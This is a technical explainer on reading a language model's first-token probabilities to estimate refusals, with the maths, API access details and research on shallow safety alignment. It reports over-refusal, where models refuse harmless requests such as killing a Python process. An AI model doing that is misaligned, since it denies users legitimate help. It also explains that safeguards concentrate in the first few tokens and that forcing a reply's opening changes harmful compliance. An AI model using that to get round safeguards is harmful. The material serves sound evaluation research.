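# Reading a language model's first-token probabilities to find refusals and alternative answers

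## What the first-token distribution is and why refusals appear in it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it on a large amount of text, which produces a base model. They then train it on example conversations and on ratings of its own replies, so that it continues a user's request with a useful answer. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse requests for harmful help. Models still answer some requests they should refuse, and they refuse some harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

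Before a language model writes the first word of a reply, it computes a probability for every word that could come first. Many refusals start with the same few words, so an evaluator can use these probabilities to get an early estimate of how likely a refusal is. This is quicker than having the model write a reply and reading it, and it also shows which other replies the model might have given.

### From text to probabilities

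Models read and write text in tokens. A token is often a whole word, but it can also be part of a word, a punctuation mark or a line break. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Many vocabularies split "I'm" into "I" and "'m", so refusals that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "I apologize" all share the first token "I".

When a user sends a request, the software puts it inside the model's chat template, a fixed frame of markers that ends with the one opening the assistant's turn. The model then makes one pass over the whole sequence. Its output at the last position is a list of raw scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little by itself. A function called softmax converts the list into probabilities. If z(v) is the logit of token v, then its probability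 is

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w)),

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes the results add up to one. Only the gaps between logits count. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.72 times as probable.

Most software returns each token's log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of its probability. A token with probability 1 has a log-probability of 0, a token with probability 0.5 has −0.69, and a token with probability 0.001 has −6.91. The probability of a longer opening is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Logarithms are convenient because they turn this product into a sum.

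The probabilities at this position make up the first-token distribution. To write a reply, the software has to pick one token from it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling picks a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after a setting such as temperature has sharpened or flattened them. The software then appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next position, repeating this until the model produces an end marker.

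One pass over the prompt gives the complete first-token distribution, including tokens that would start only one reply in a million. A sampled reply shows only one draw from that distribution, and a greedy reply shows only the most likely token.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a user asks a model, "How do I kill a Python process?" The question is harmless because it is about stopping a program, but the verb "kill" sounds violent. The model's first-token distribution gives "I" a probability of 0.92, "To" 0.05 and "It" 0.02. Another 100 tokens share the remaining 0.01, and for simplicity, the rest of the vocabulary has zero probability.

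| First token | Probability | Log-probability | A likely continuation | Response mode it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.92 | −0.08 | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | Refusal |
| "To" | 0.05 | −3.00 | "To kill a Python process, first find its process ID." | Direct answer |
| "It" | 0.02 | −3.91 | "It can be risky to force a program to stop, but…" | Hedged answer |
| 100 others | 0.01 in all | −9.21 each, if equal | Various | Unclear |

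The log-probability of "I" is 2.91 higher than that of "To", which makes "I" 18.4 times as probable. The logits of the two tokens also differ by 2.91, because each log-probability is the token's logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens.

The first-token distribution directly shows the 5% probability of "To". Greedy decoding would begin this reply with "I" every time, so an evaluator who saw only greedy replies would probably record only a refusal. Sampling does somewhat better, but ten independent samples would all miss "To" about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power), and an evaluator needs 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

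The last column of the table contains guesses, and some are safer than others. "To" followed by the user's own verb is a common way to start instructions. A model trained for *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026), a study of over-refusal, answered "How do I terminate a C program?" with "To terminate a C program, you can use the exit() function". "I" usually means a refusal on a prompt like this one, though it could also open "I assume you are using Linux". "It" is the least certain of the three. The same paper includes a reply to a question about blowing up a house that begins "It is highly illegal and dangerous", which is a refusal without an apology first. The 0.92 in the example is therefore the probability of a token, and the probability of a refusal may be somewhat lower or higher.

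### Stock openings

The method works to the extent that refusals begin with the same few words, and in the chat models of 2023 and 2024 they usually did. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) sent two models the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

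They also tested how much a refusal depends on its opening words. They took the base versions of the models, which had had no safety training, and made their replies start with a fixed phrase. GPT-4 then judged whether the finished replies were harmful. Without a fixed phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. The rates fell to 14.4% and 14.1% when replies started with "I apologize", to 8.1% and 3.9% with "I am unable", and to 2.1% and 1.0% with "I apologize, but I cannot". Ordinary writing contains many sentences that begin with "I cannot" and go on to decline something, so a base model has already learned to continue them that way.

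This leaves safety training with an easy route. If it makes a refusal opening very likely, the rest of the refusal will mostly follow from what the base model could do before. Qi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing tuned and base models position by position. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a tuned distribution p and a base distribution q is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)).

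The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they differ more. The researchers paired each of the 330 instructions with a harmful answer from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards no longer worked, then computed the divergence at each token of that answer. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over later ones for both the Llama and the Gemma models. Far into a harmful answer, the tuned model's predictions were close to those of its base model.

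Qi and colleagues attribute this partly to how developers train models. People who write example replies do not naturally write ones that start to comply and then refuse. Training on rated replies has the same gap, because once a model opens nearly every reply to a harmful request with a refusal, the ratings can hardly affect what it writes after other openings.

A second explanation is that the early tokens of a refusal get a stronger training signal than the later ones. Training on an example refusal raises the probability of each of its tokens. Under the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the right token, the push on that token's logit equals 1 − p. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a base model gives "I" a probability of 0.10 as the first token of its reply, so the push is 0.90. After "I'm sorry, but I", the same model might already give "can't" a probability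 of 0.90, so the push is only 0.10. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on this idea in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They assume that, past some position, the base model gives every next token of the example a probability above 1 − ε. The squared size of the softmax function's derivative is then below 2ε at those positions, so late tokens contribute little to training.

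Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. In the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions in both kinds of text. But they describe exact-token probabilities of around 0.5 as high for ordinary language, which is far from near-certainty. When ε is 0.5, the bound equals 1, which holds for any softmax, so the theorem gives no guarantee there. Later tokens of a refusal still tend to be easier for the base model to predict, so training tends to change them less.

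### What the distribution looks like on real requests

Qi and colleagues counted openings in finished replies. Burdisso, Baroudi and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities directly in *SDialog*, a paper on a Python toolkit for building and studying conversational systems. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct harmful requests from published safety benchmarks and harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. For each request, they applied softmax to the model's output at the first position of the reply, then averaged each token's probability over all requests of each kind. "I" averaged 0.95 on harmful requests, while the highest average on harmless ones was 0.26, for "Here".

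The contrast is large, but the model could still have been nearly certain how to begin each harmless reply, despite the average of 0.26. If the replies to four requests opened almost certainly with four different words, each word would also average about 0.25. The result shows that replies to harmless requests have no common opening, which an evaluator needs for "I" to stand out. The averages don't show how the model behaves on a request like the Python question, which is harmless but resembles a harmful one. *SafeSteer* (2026), which presents a newer safety-training method, similarly describes the same Llama model's safeguards as concentrated in the very first few output tokens.

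A model's internal activations can also be used to predict refusals. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier to predict whether the greedy reply would be a refusal. It used activations at the last token of the prompt, the position from which the model computes its first-token distribution. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every refused prompt ranks above every answered one, the classifier scored between 0.992 and 0.996 in all seven models tested, including Qwen3.8-27B and three Gemma 4 models. So the information that a refusal is coming is present before the model writes anything, in recent models as well as old ones. However, the classifier learned from labeled examples and could use all the activations. The probability of "I" is a much narrower summary of the same state and may lose some of the information the classifier found.

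Training on stock refusals also changes the shape of the distribution. Kim and Kim trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, varying only the refusals in the safety examples. In one version, each refusal began with a stock sentence ("I'm sorry, but I cannot…") and then gave a reason. In another, they deleted the stock sentence and kept the reason. They compared the entropy of the first-token distribution, −Σ p(v) ln p(v), which is low when a few tokens have most of the probability. In the Python example it is 0.40, and it would be 4.63 if all 103 tokens were equally likely. Llama-3.1-8B had lower entropy when trained with the stock sentences than without them, both on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look harmful.

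The first model also reacted more to single words. Kim and Kim removed words from prompts to find which ones the entropy depended on. In the first model, risky-sounding words dominated in 48 of 79 harmless prompts from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, compared with none in the second model, which had learned only reasons. The first model answered 39% of the harmless XSTest prompts and the second answered 71%. Both complied with 2% of one set of harmful requests, but on another set the second model complied with 6% and the first with 2%. Sensitivity to single words could explain why "I" has a first-token probability of 0.92 after a question about killing a Python process. The word "kill" has preceded stock refusals so often in training that it makes their opening more likely.

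Kim and Kim also tested that link directly by attaching the stock sentence only to training refusals whose request contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" questions that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. When it was "kill", the share for harmless "kill" questions fell from 82% to 76%, a difference of three questions out of fifty. Both drops fit the explanation, but the effect was small for "kill", the verb in the example.

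### How far the openings vary

Some models are close to ideal for a first-token reading because they often refuse in the same words. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models word their refusals, found that 72% of the 144 bare refusals from OpenAI's GPT-4o were identical: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." Llama-3.1-8B had a different stock refusal, "I can't fulfill that request," which also begins with "I". In the same study, newer models refused in more varied wording and more often gave reasons.

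How uniform a model's refusals look also depends on the prompts. Qwen2.5-7B's looked nearly uniform on plainly harmful requests, where 87 of the 91 greedy refusals that Howard and colleagues collected began "I'm sorry, but I". But on a broader mix of prompts from three benchmarks, a list of known refusal openings missed 20.3% of its refusals, compared with 2.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's. Across all seven models, most of the missed refusals opened by deflecting the question, pushing back, or using refusal wording that was not on the list. Few began as if to comply.

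Kim and Kim show that changing the training data can be enough to change how a refusal opens. Their model whose training refusals gave only reasons still refuses, but a refusal that begins "It is highly illegal" adds nothing to the probability of "I" as the first token. Placing the stock sentence in the middle or at the end of the training refusals also removes it from the first position. An evaluator who treated "I" as the sign of refusal because it worked for another model would then record a low refusal rate for a model that routinely refuses. *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) notes that a metric that adds up the probabilities of refusal openings at the first position requires someone to list those openings by hand. This list, called the refusal-token set, has to fit the model being tested.

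### Training that moves the decision past the opening

A refusal that is worded differently still comes at the start of the reply. Two training methods from late 2026 teach the model to write other text before the refusal, which is a harder problem for anyone who reads only the first token.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models that write out their reasoning in a thinking block before the visible answer. The model first learns to follow a fixed order: assess the request, identify its intent, justify the judgment, refuse, and redirect the user to something safe. Further training rewards sound safety reasoning and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. On safety data, the KL divergence from the base model, computed at each position, stayed high through the whole response, whereas Qi and colleagues had seen it drop after a few tokens. On general tasks it stayed low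 throughout.

The first token of such a model may still help an evaluator detect refusals. KL divergence of this kind measures how much training changed the predictions at a position, not how well that position separates refusals from answers. A model could differ from its base at every token and still open each refusal with "I'm sorry". The order of the text is a more serious obstacle to detecting refusals from the first token. If the refusal is the fourth step in a sequence, the first token belongs to the assessment, which may well begin the same way for harmful and harmless requests.

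*ShallowDefend* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to write three labeled parts: an assessment of what the user wants, a decision (COMPLY or REFUSE, with SAFE-REDIRECT as a third option in one variant), and then the reply. Ma and colleagues compared the trained model with one without this training, given the same instructions. The divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision word, and faded after it. When they forced even the model without this training to write REFUSE, the reply that followed was safe in every case.

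Such a reply begins with the first token of the label "Assessment", whatever the user asked. If the model keeps to the format, that token has a probability near 1 for both the Python question and a request to build a bomb, so a refusal score based on "I" would be near zero for both. The useful distribution is at the decision word, where an evaluator can compare the probabilities of REFUSE and COMPLY using the same softmax formula.

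That reading costs more than one at the first position. The probabilities at the decision word depend on the assessment that the model has just written, and a second sample might contain a different assessment and lead to a different decision. The overall probability of a refusal decision is a sum over all possible assessments a,

P(REFUSE) = Σ P(a) P(REFUSE | a),

and no single pass over the prompt can supply it. Suppose the Python question draws an assessment that mentions software nine times out of ten, after which REFUSE has a probability of 0.02, and one that dwells on the word "kill" the tenth time, after which REFUSE has 0.90. The overall figure is 0.108. An evaluator who samples one assessment and reads the decision there will see either 0.02 or 0.90.

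## Obtaining the distribution from a model or an API

An evaluator can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it, and compute the whole first-token distribution. A commercial model runs on the provider's servers, so the evaluator gets only what the API returns. For some models, the API returns up to 20 tokens with their log-probabilities, but for the strongest models of late 2026 it usually returns only the text of the reply.

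### Reading an open-weight model

The procedure has five steps.

1. Write the conversation as a list of messages, starting with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) if the test uses one, and ending with the user's request.
2. Apply the model's own chat template, including the marker that opens the assistant's turn. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the function `apply_chat_template` does this if the option `add_generation_prompt` is set to true.
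3. Run one forward pass over the resulting tokens. The model does not need to generate any text.
4. Take the logits at the last position and apply softmax.
5. Sort the tokens by probability and print the top 20 or so, each with its ID number, its text and its log-probability.

Padding can cause an error at step 4. Evaluators often run many prompts at once, and the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones to make them all the same length. If the padding comes at the end, the last position of a short prompt is a padding token, and the logits there are meaningless. Padding at the start avoids this.

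Rounding can also distort the probabilities. Many models compute their logits in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. Two tokens whose logits differ by less than that can end up with the same value, and a difference of one step changes the ratio of their probabilities by 13%. Computing the softmax in 32-bit arithmetic prevents further rounding but can't restore the precision already lost in the logits. The rounding hardly matters when "I" has a probability of 0.92 and "To" has 0.05, but it can swap the order of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities.

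A quick check of the procedure is to generate one greedy reply with the same software and no penalties. Its first token should be the most probable token in the list.

### How small changes to the prompt alter the reading

The model predicts the token that follows the exact sequence it receives. If that sequence ends before the template does, the prediction at the last position is for the next template token instead of the first token of the reply. This mistake is usually obvious from the most likely tokens.

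| Mistake in the prompt | What usually tops the list |
|---|---|
| The marker opening the assistant's turn is missing | The first token of that marker |
| The line breaks after that marker are missing | A line break |
| The marker closing the user's turn is missing too | The closing marker, or words that continue the user's question |

In all three cases, "I" has a very low probability whatever the user asked. A script that prints only this probability would make it look as if the model almost never refuses, so it is a good idea to look at the full list for a few prompts before running the rest.

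Spaces cause errors that are harder to notice. Most vocabularies contain one token for "I" and another for "I" with a space in front of it. Which one starts a reply depends on how the template ends, and an evaluator who looks up the wrong one will find almost no probability there. A stray space at the end of the prompt also makes the model's predictions less reliable. The tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) normally attaches a space to the word after it, so a separate space followed by a word is rare in training text. The simplest safeguard is to take token IDs from replies the model has written, instead of typing the words and converting them.

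Some templates also add text that the evaluator did not write. Qwen2.5's template adds a short default system prompt if the conversation has none. Llama 3.2's adds the current date, so the same request gives a slightly different token sequence the next day. Saving the finished prompt as text with the results makes these additions visible.

Changing the system prompt can shift the first-token probabilities more than any of these mistakes. Suppose the system prompt for the Python question says that the model is a programming assistant. "Kill" now has an obvious technical meaning, and the probability of "I" might fall from 0.92 to 0.10 (an invented figure). Each reading is correct for its own prompt.

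Such context affects some models much more than others. In the framing test of the benchmark RefusalBench, changing the framing moved the refusal rate by at most 6.7 percentage points for some models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for others. For models in the second group, a refusal rate is of little use unless the framing is reported with it. To learn how a deployed product behaves, an evaluator needs that product's system prompt. To compare models, an evaluator should repeat the reading under several system prompts.

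With a commercial API, the provider applies the template and can change it between models. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the Responses API, OpenAI's main interface for developers, places a request's top-level instructions after the user's input for models from GPT-6.2 onward. Two models can therefore receive the parts of the same request in different orders.

### Raw and processed log-probabilities

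Evaluators with many prompts usually run an open-weight model through server software, which can return log-probabilities along with the text. The server may change the model's logits according to the user's settings before it draws a token. Raw log-probabilities come from the logits before these changes, and processed log-probabilities come from the logits after them.

vLLM, an open-source server program, returns raw log-probabilities by default. It computes them first and then prepares the logits for sampling in a fixed order:

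- It restricts the choice to a list of allowed tokens, if there is one, and excludes banned words.
- It adds any bias the user has set for particular tokens, then applies penalties for repetition.
- It divides the logits by the temperature.
- It removes unlikely tokens. Min-p drops tokens whose probability is too small a fraction of the top token's, top-k keeps only the k most probable, and top-p keeps the smallest group of top tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

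The `logprobs_mode` setting controls what the server returns. The default, `raw_logprobs`, gives log-probabilities before these steps, and `processed_logprobs` gives them after. Two other modes return logits, which need a softmax to become probabilities. A positive number in the output means the server returned logits, because a log-probability is never above zero.

The choice between raw and processed probabilities can change the numbers a lot. Dividing the logits by a temperature T makes each token's new probability proportional to p^(1/T), where p is its raw probability. At a temperature of 0.5, this squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. In the Python example, "I" rises from 0.92 to 0.997 and "To" falls from 0.05 to 0.003. With a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, "I" alone reaches 0.9, so every other token is removed. The processed log-probability of "To" is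 then minus infinity, although its raw probability is 0.05.

Raw values are the right choice for studying the model itself, while processed values describe what users get under particular settings. An evaluator can compute processed values from the full raw distribution and the settings, but can't recover the full raw distribution from processed values once truncation has removed tokens.

vLLM's previous engine, V0, returned values computed after penalties and temperature, so old and new installations can give different values for the same request. To check which kind a server returns, an evaluator can send the same prompt at temperatures of 1 and 0.5, with all other settings off. If the values are raw, they stay the same apart from rounding. If they are processed, the gap between any two tokens' log-probabilities doubles. For "I" and "To", it would go from 2.91 to 5.82.

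Comparing temperature 1 with temperature 0 can't distinguish raw from processed probabilities in vLLM, because the server uses greedy decoding at temperature 0 and skips dividing by the temperature. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens doesn't help either, since both kinds sum to one.

vLLM can also return the whole vocabulary if the number of requested log-probabilities is −1, or only the values for a list of chosen token IDs. The second option suits an evaluator who already knows the model's refusal-token set.

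### When the API returns only 20 tokens

Commercial APIs that return log-probabilities give them for only the most likely tokens. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for the company's older chat interface, lists a maximum of 20 tokens per position and notes that the API sometimes returns fewer. A first-token reading needs `logprobs` set to true, `top_logprobs` set to 20, and only one token of output.

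The probability of the unlisted tokens is unknown one by one, but their total is known. Let L be the combined probability of the refusal tokens in the returned list, and let M be one minus the sum of all returned probabilities. M is the missing mass. At one extreme, none of it belongs to refusal tokens, and at the other, all of it does. So the probability R that the reply begins with a refusal token satisfies

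L ≤ R ≤ L + M.

In the Python example, the limits on R are very close. The top 20 tokens are "I", "To", "It" and 17 of the 100 minor tokens, which have a probability of 0.0001 each. The probabilities of these 20 tokens add up to 0.9917, so M is 0.0083. If "I" is the only refusal token on the list, R is between 0.92 and 0.9283.

A flatter distribution widens the range of possible values for R. In an invented example, the 20 returned tokens add up to 0.70 and include "I" at 0.04 and "Sorry" at 0.02. Then L is 0.06, M is 0.30, and R could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.36. An evaluator who reported 0.06 might be missing up to five-sixths of the refusals.

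The list contains one more piece of information that narrows this range. No unlisted token can be more probable than the last one on the list. If the 20th token has a probability of 0.008 and the model's refusal-token set has six members, the four unlisted members have at most 0.032 between them. The upper limit falls from 0.36 to 0.092. In general,

R ≤ L + min(M, k × q),

where k is the number of refusal tokens missing from the list and q is the lowest probability among the top 20. This tighter limit is only as good as the refusal-token set. If the model also begins refusals with words that the evaluator has not thought of, the first limit still covers the unlisted ones, but the second does not.

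Two features of OpenAI's output can distort a score. If the token the model generated is outside the top 20, OpenAI returns −9999.0 in place of its log-probability. An evaluator should treat this as a missing value, because one such entry among 99 ordinary ones lowers the average log-probability to about −100. The response also lists log-probabilities for ordinary content and refusal text separately, so a script that reads only the content list could miss refusals.

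Both limits assume that the returned numbers are raw probabilities. If a service returned values after truncation, the listed probabilities could add up to one, and M would be zero no matter how much probability the truncation had removed. Users of commercial APIs have also reported that returned lists may omit special tokens, such as the end-of-turn marker, and that the values may differ from the distribution the service samples from. An omitted token does little harm if the service has not rescaled the other probabilities, because its probability becomes part of the missing mass.

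The second report is more serious, but an evaluator can test it on any model that returns log-probabilities, for example by drawing 1,000 one-token replies at temperature 1 and counting how many begin with "I". If the reported probability of 0.92 is right, the share should be between 0.903 and 0.937 about 95% of the time.

### Which current models return log-probabilities

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. For OpenAI's models, whether an evaluator can get log-probabilities depends on whether the model reasons first. The table shows availability as of early December 2026.

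| Model | Log-probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | Only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | Deprecated |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | No | Ignored |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Not in the release note | Probably unsupported |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not among the listed settings | No |

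**OpenAI.** The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons, and `none` turns reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and log-probability settings unless reasoning effort is `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer `none`, so developers cannot get log-probabilities from them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists custom temperatures and log-probabilities as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra at its release on September 3.

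GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer `none`. The rule implies but doesn't state that they accept these settings with reasoning off, and a single test request would show whether they do. The evaluator has to set `none` explicitly for GPT-6.1 Terra because its default is `medium`. The result then describes the model without reasoning, which may refuse more or less often than it does at its default setting.

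Developers can't get first-token probabilities this way from OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which were released on November 17. OpenAI tells developers to omit temperature and log-probabilities from requests to both models and to replace an effort of `none` with `low`.

Older OpenAI models give more access to their token probabilities, but many will soon be shut down. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which return log-probabilities and do not reason before answering, on January 14, 2027, and GPT-5.1 on April 1 of that year. After those dates, nobody outside OpenAI will be able to repeat readings taken from these models.

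For the GPT-5 models, the most detailed information comes from users. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user found that GPT-5.1 returned log-probabilities through the Responses API when the request used the `include` setting as well as `top_logprobs`. With `top_logprobs` alone, the request succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. Other GPT-5 models rejected the request with an error saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

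Some of the confusion comes from default settings, which differ between models. A user-compiled table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix* lists `none` as GPT-5.2's default reasoning effort, so the model accepts a temperature unless the developer turns reasoning on. A user in another thread, *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, found that when a request omits the reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature and GPT-5.5 does not. Setting the effort explicitly in every request avoids depending on these defaults.

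Google's *Content generation parameters*, which covers its Vertex AI cloud service, describes two settings that an evaluator needs for a first-token reading. `responseLogprobs` returns the log-probability of each token the model chose, and `logprobs` adds the alternatives.

Newer Gemini models do not return log-probabilities. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that log-probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, through either of Google's APIs. A reply said this was intended and that 3.X models no longer return them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one matches what J_Kvt saw. Another user, in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, found that Google's newer Interactions API lacks the log-probability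 fields altogether.

That leaves the 2.5 models, but since September 18 Google has limited them to people who had actively used them before (Google, 2026), so a new evaluator may not be able to get access. Gemini 4 Argon came out on October 13. Google's release notes for it do not mention log-probabilities, and the forum reply covers only the 3.X models, so the evaluator would have to send a test request to see whether it returns them.

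Google deprecated the temperature, top-p and top-k settings on July 21. Citing Google's migration guide, Schmalbach, a software developer who blogs about language models, reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these settings in a request but ignore them. Because the request returns no error, an evaluator who compared refusal rates at temperatures of 0.2 and 1.0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash would find no difference beyond chance and might conclude that temperature has no effect on refusals. Google's *モデル構成を使用してレスポンスを制御する*, a Japanese-language guide for app developers, lists all three settings as unsupported on the latest general-use Gemini models, which probably include Gemini 4 Argon.

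Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* does not include log-probabilities in its list of settings the two models share. It tells developers to omit temperature, top-p and top-k. Thinking is always on, and a request returns an error if it tries to turn thinking off or supplies the first words of the reply. An evaluator therefore can't use a forced opening on these models either.

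The allowed settings differ for earlier Claude models. On Amazon's cloud service, Claude Fable 5's temperature must be 1.0 or left unset, and its top-p must be at least 0.99, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*. Developers can turn off thinking in Claude Opus 5 when the effort level is high or lower, so an evaluator can at least sample replies that begin with the visible answer.

### Refusals that do not come from the model

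Some API refusals have no first token to read. Safety classifiers, which are separate programs, can decline a request to Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic marks such a response with the stop reason `refusal` and a category, and advises developers to check these before reading the text. Developers can also have the service pass a declined request to Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who leaves this option on may record an answer from Opus 5 as one from Fable 5.2.

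OpenAI's chat API similarly returns the finish reason `content_filter` when its filters have removed content from a response. An evaluator should count these cases separately from refusals that the model writes. The user gets no answer in either case, but a first-token distribution doesn't show the filtered cases.

The model's name can also be misleading. Since October 8, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. A script written in August to query 3.5 or 3.7 Flash still runs, but its new results come from a different model.

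If an API doesn't return log-probabilities, an evaluator can estimate the probability of each opening by sampling many replies and counting how often it occurs. With 400 replies, the estimate for an opening with a true probability of 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.011.

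## Turning the distribution into a refusal score

A refusal score reduces the first-token distribution to a single number for each request. Evaluators can rank requests by this score, average it over a benchmark, or count the requests that score above a threshold. Researchers have built such scores by adding up the probabilities of a few tokens, computing the probability of whole phrases, training a classifier on the distribution, or training the model to begin every refusal with a special token.

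### Adding up refusal tokens

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, wanted to check many prompts without generating a full reply to each. They listed the tokens that usually begin each model's refusals and added up their probabilities. If R is this refusal-token set, then

P(R) = Σ p(t),

where the sum runs over the tokens t in R. Their score is the log-odds of this probability:

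score = ln( P(R) / (1 − P(R)) ).

In the Python example, "I" is the only member of R, so P(R) is 0.92 and the score is ln(0.92/0.08), or about 2.44. A score of 0 means a refusal token is as likely as not, and a negative score means a non-refusal token is more likely.

Log-odds spread out the probabilities near 0 and 1. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the chance of any other opening from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and it moves the score from 4.60 to 6.91. If rounding turns P(R) into exactly 1, the score becomes infinite. To avoid this, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of all the other tokens instead of subtracting P(R) from 1.

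The plain probability is usually better than the log-odds for averaging over many prompts. Suppose one prompt has a P(R) of 0.5 and another has 0.9999. Their mean probability is 0.75, which is the share of replies that would begin with a refusal token. Their mean log-odds is 4.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.99, because the extreme prompt dominates.

The sets that Arditi and colleagues used contain only one or two tokens each.

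| Model family | Usual start of a refusal | Token IDs in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 Instruct | "I cannot" | 40 |
| Llama-2 Chat | "I cannot" | 306 |
| Gemma IT | "I cannot" | 235285 |
| Yi Chat | "I'm sorry" | 59597 |
| Qwen Chat | "I'm sorry" or "As an AI" | 40 and 2121 |

Most of these refusals begin with "I", but the token ID for "I" differs between vocabularies. A script that used 40, the ID from another vocabulary, would read the probability of an unrelated token in Gemma. Copying IDs from the paper is also risky, because its table lists Gemma's ID as 235285 while a figure caption lists 234285, so at least one is a misprint.

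This score requires one forward pass per prompt, and it works with a top-20 list as long as the refusal tokens are likely enough to appear there. It misses refusals that begin with a token outside the set, and it also counts ordinary answers that share a first token with a refusal. For example, a reply to a request for a cover letter might start "I am writing to apply", which would raise the score as much as an apology would.

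Arditi and colleagues showed that the score separates harmful from harmless instructions for Gemma 2B IT. The harmless instructions came from Alpaca, so few looked dangerous. The researchers also used the score to filter their test and validation data, removing harmful instructions that scored below 0 and harmless ones that scored above 0. This suited their purpose, but an evaluator should not validate the score on data filtered this way, because the filtering removes many of the prompts on which the score might be wrong.

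The same sum can be computed later in a reply. *Self-Guard* (2026) computes it for the token that follows certain pivot words in the output of reasoning models.

### The probability of a phrase

A longer opening is less ambiguous than a single token. "I" can start almost anything, while "I'm sorry, but I can't" nearly always starts a refusal. The probability of a phrase y with tokens y₁ to yₙ, given the prompt x, is the product

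P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

The evaluator already knows the phrase, so the model does not have to generate it. One pass over the prompt with the phrase appended gives the probability of each token in the phrase.

In the Python example, suppose that after "I" the model gives "'m" a probability of 0.90 and "cannot" 0.06, and that after "I'm" it gives "sorry" 0.98. Then "I'm sorry" has a probability of 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.98 = 0.811, and "I cannot" has 0.92 × 0.06 = 0.055. Their sum is 0.866. The remaining 0.054 of the original 0.92 belongs to other sentences that begin with "I", such as "I assume you are using Linux".

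A list of phrases can cover several kinds of refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reducing over-refusal, defines refusal probability as the sum of P(y | x) over a fixed list of phrases. The list includes "I apologize", "I cannot" and "It is illegal", so the sum can detect some refusals that begin with "It" without counting every reply that does. But some of the phrases could also open useful answers. A good answer to the Python question might begin with "It is not recommended to", which is on the list, before explaining a safer method.

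The sum is a true probability only if no phrase on the list is the start of another. The list Lu and colleagues used contains both "I'm not able" and a longer phrase that starts with "I'm not able to provide you with". Any reply that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one, so the sum counts it twice.

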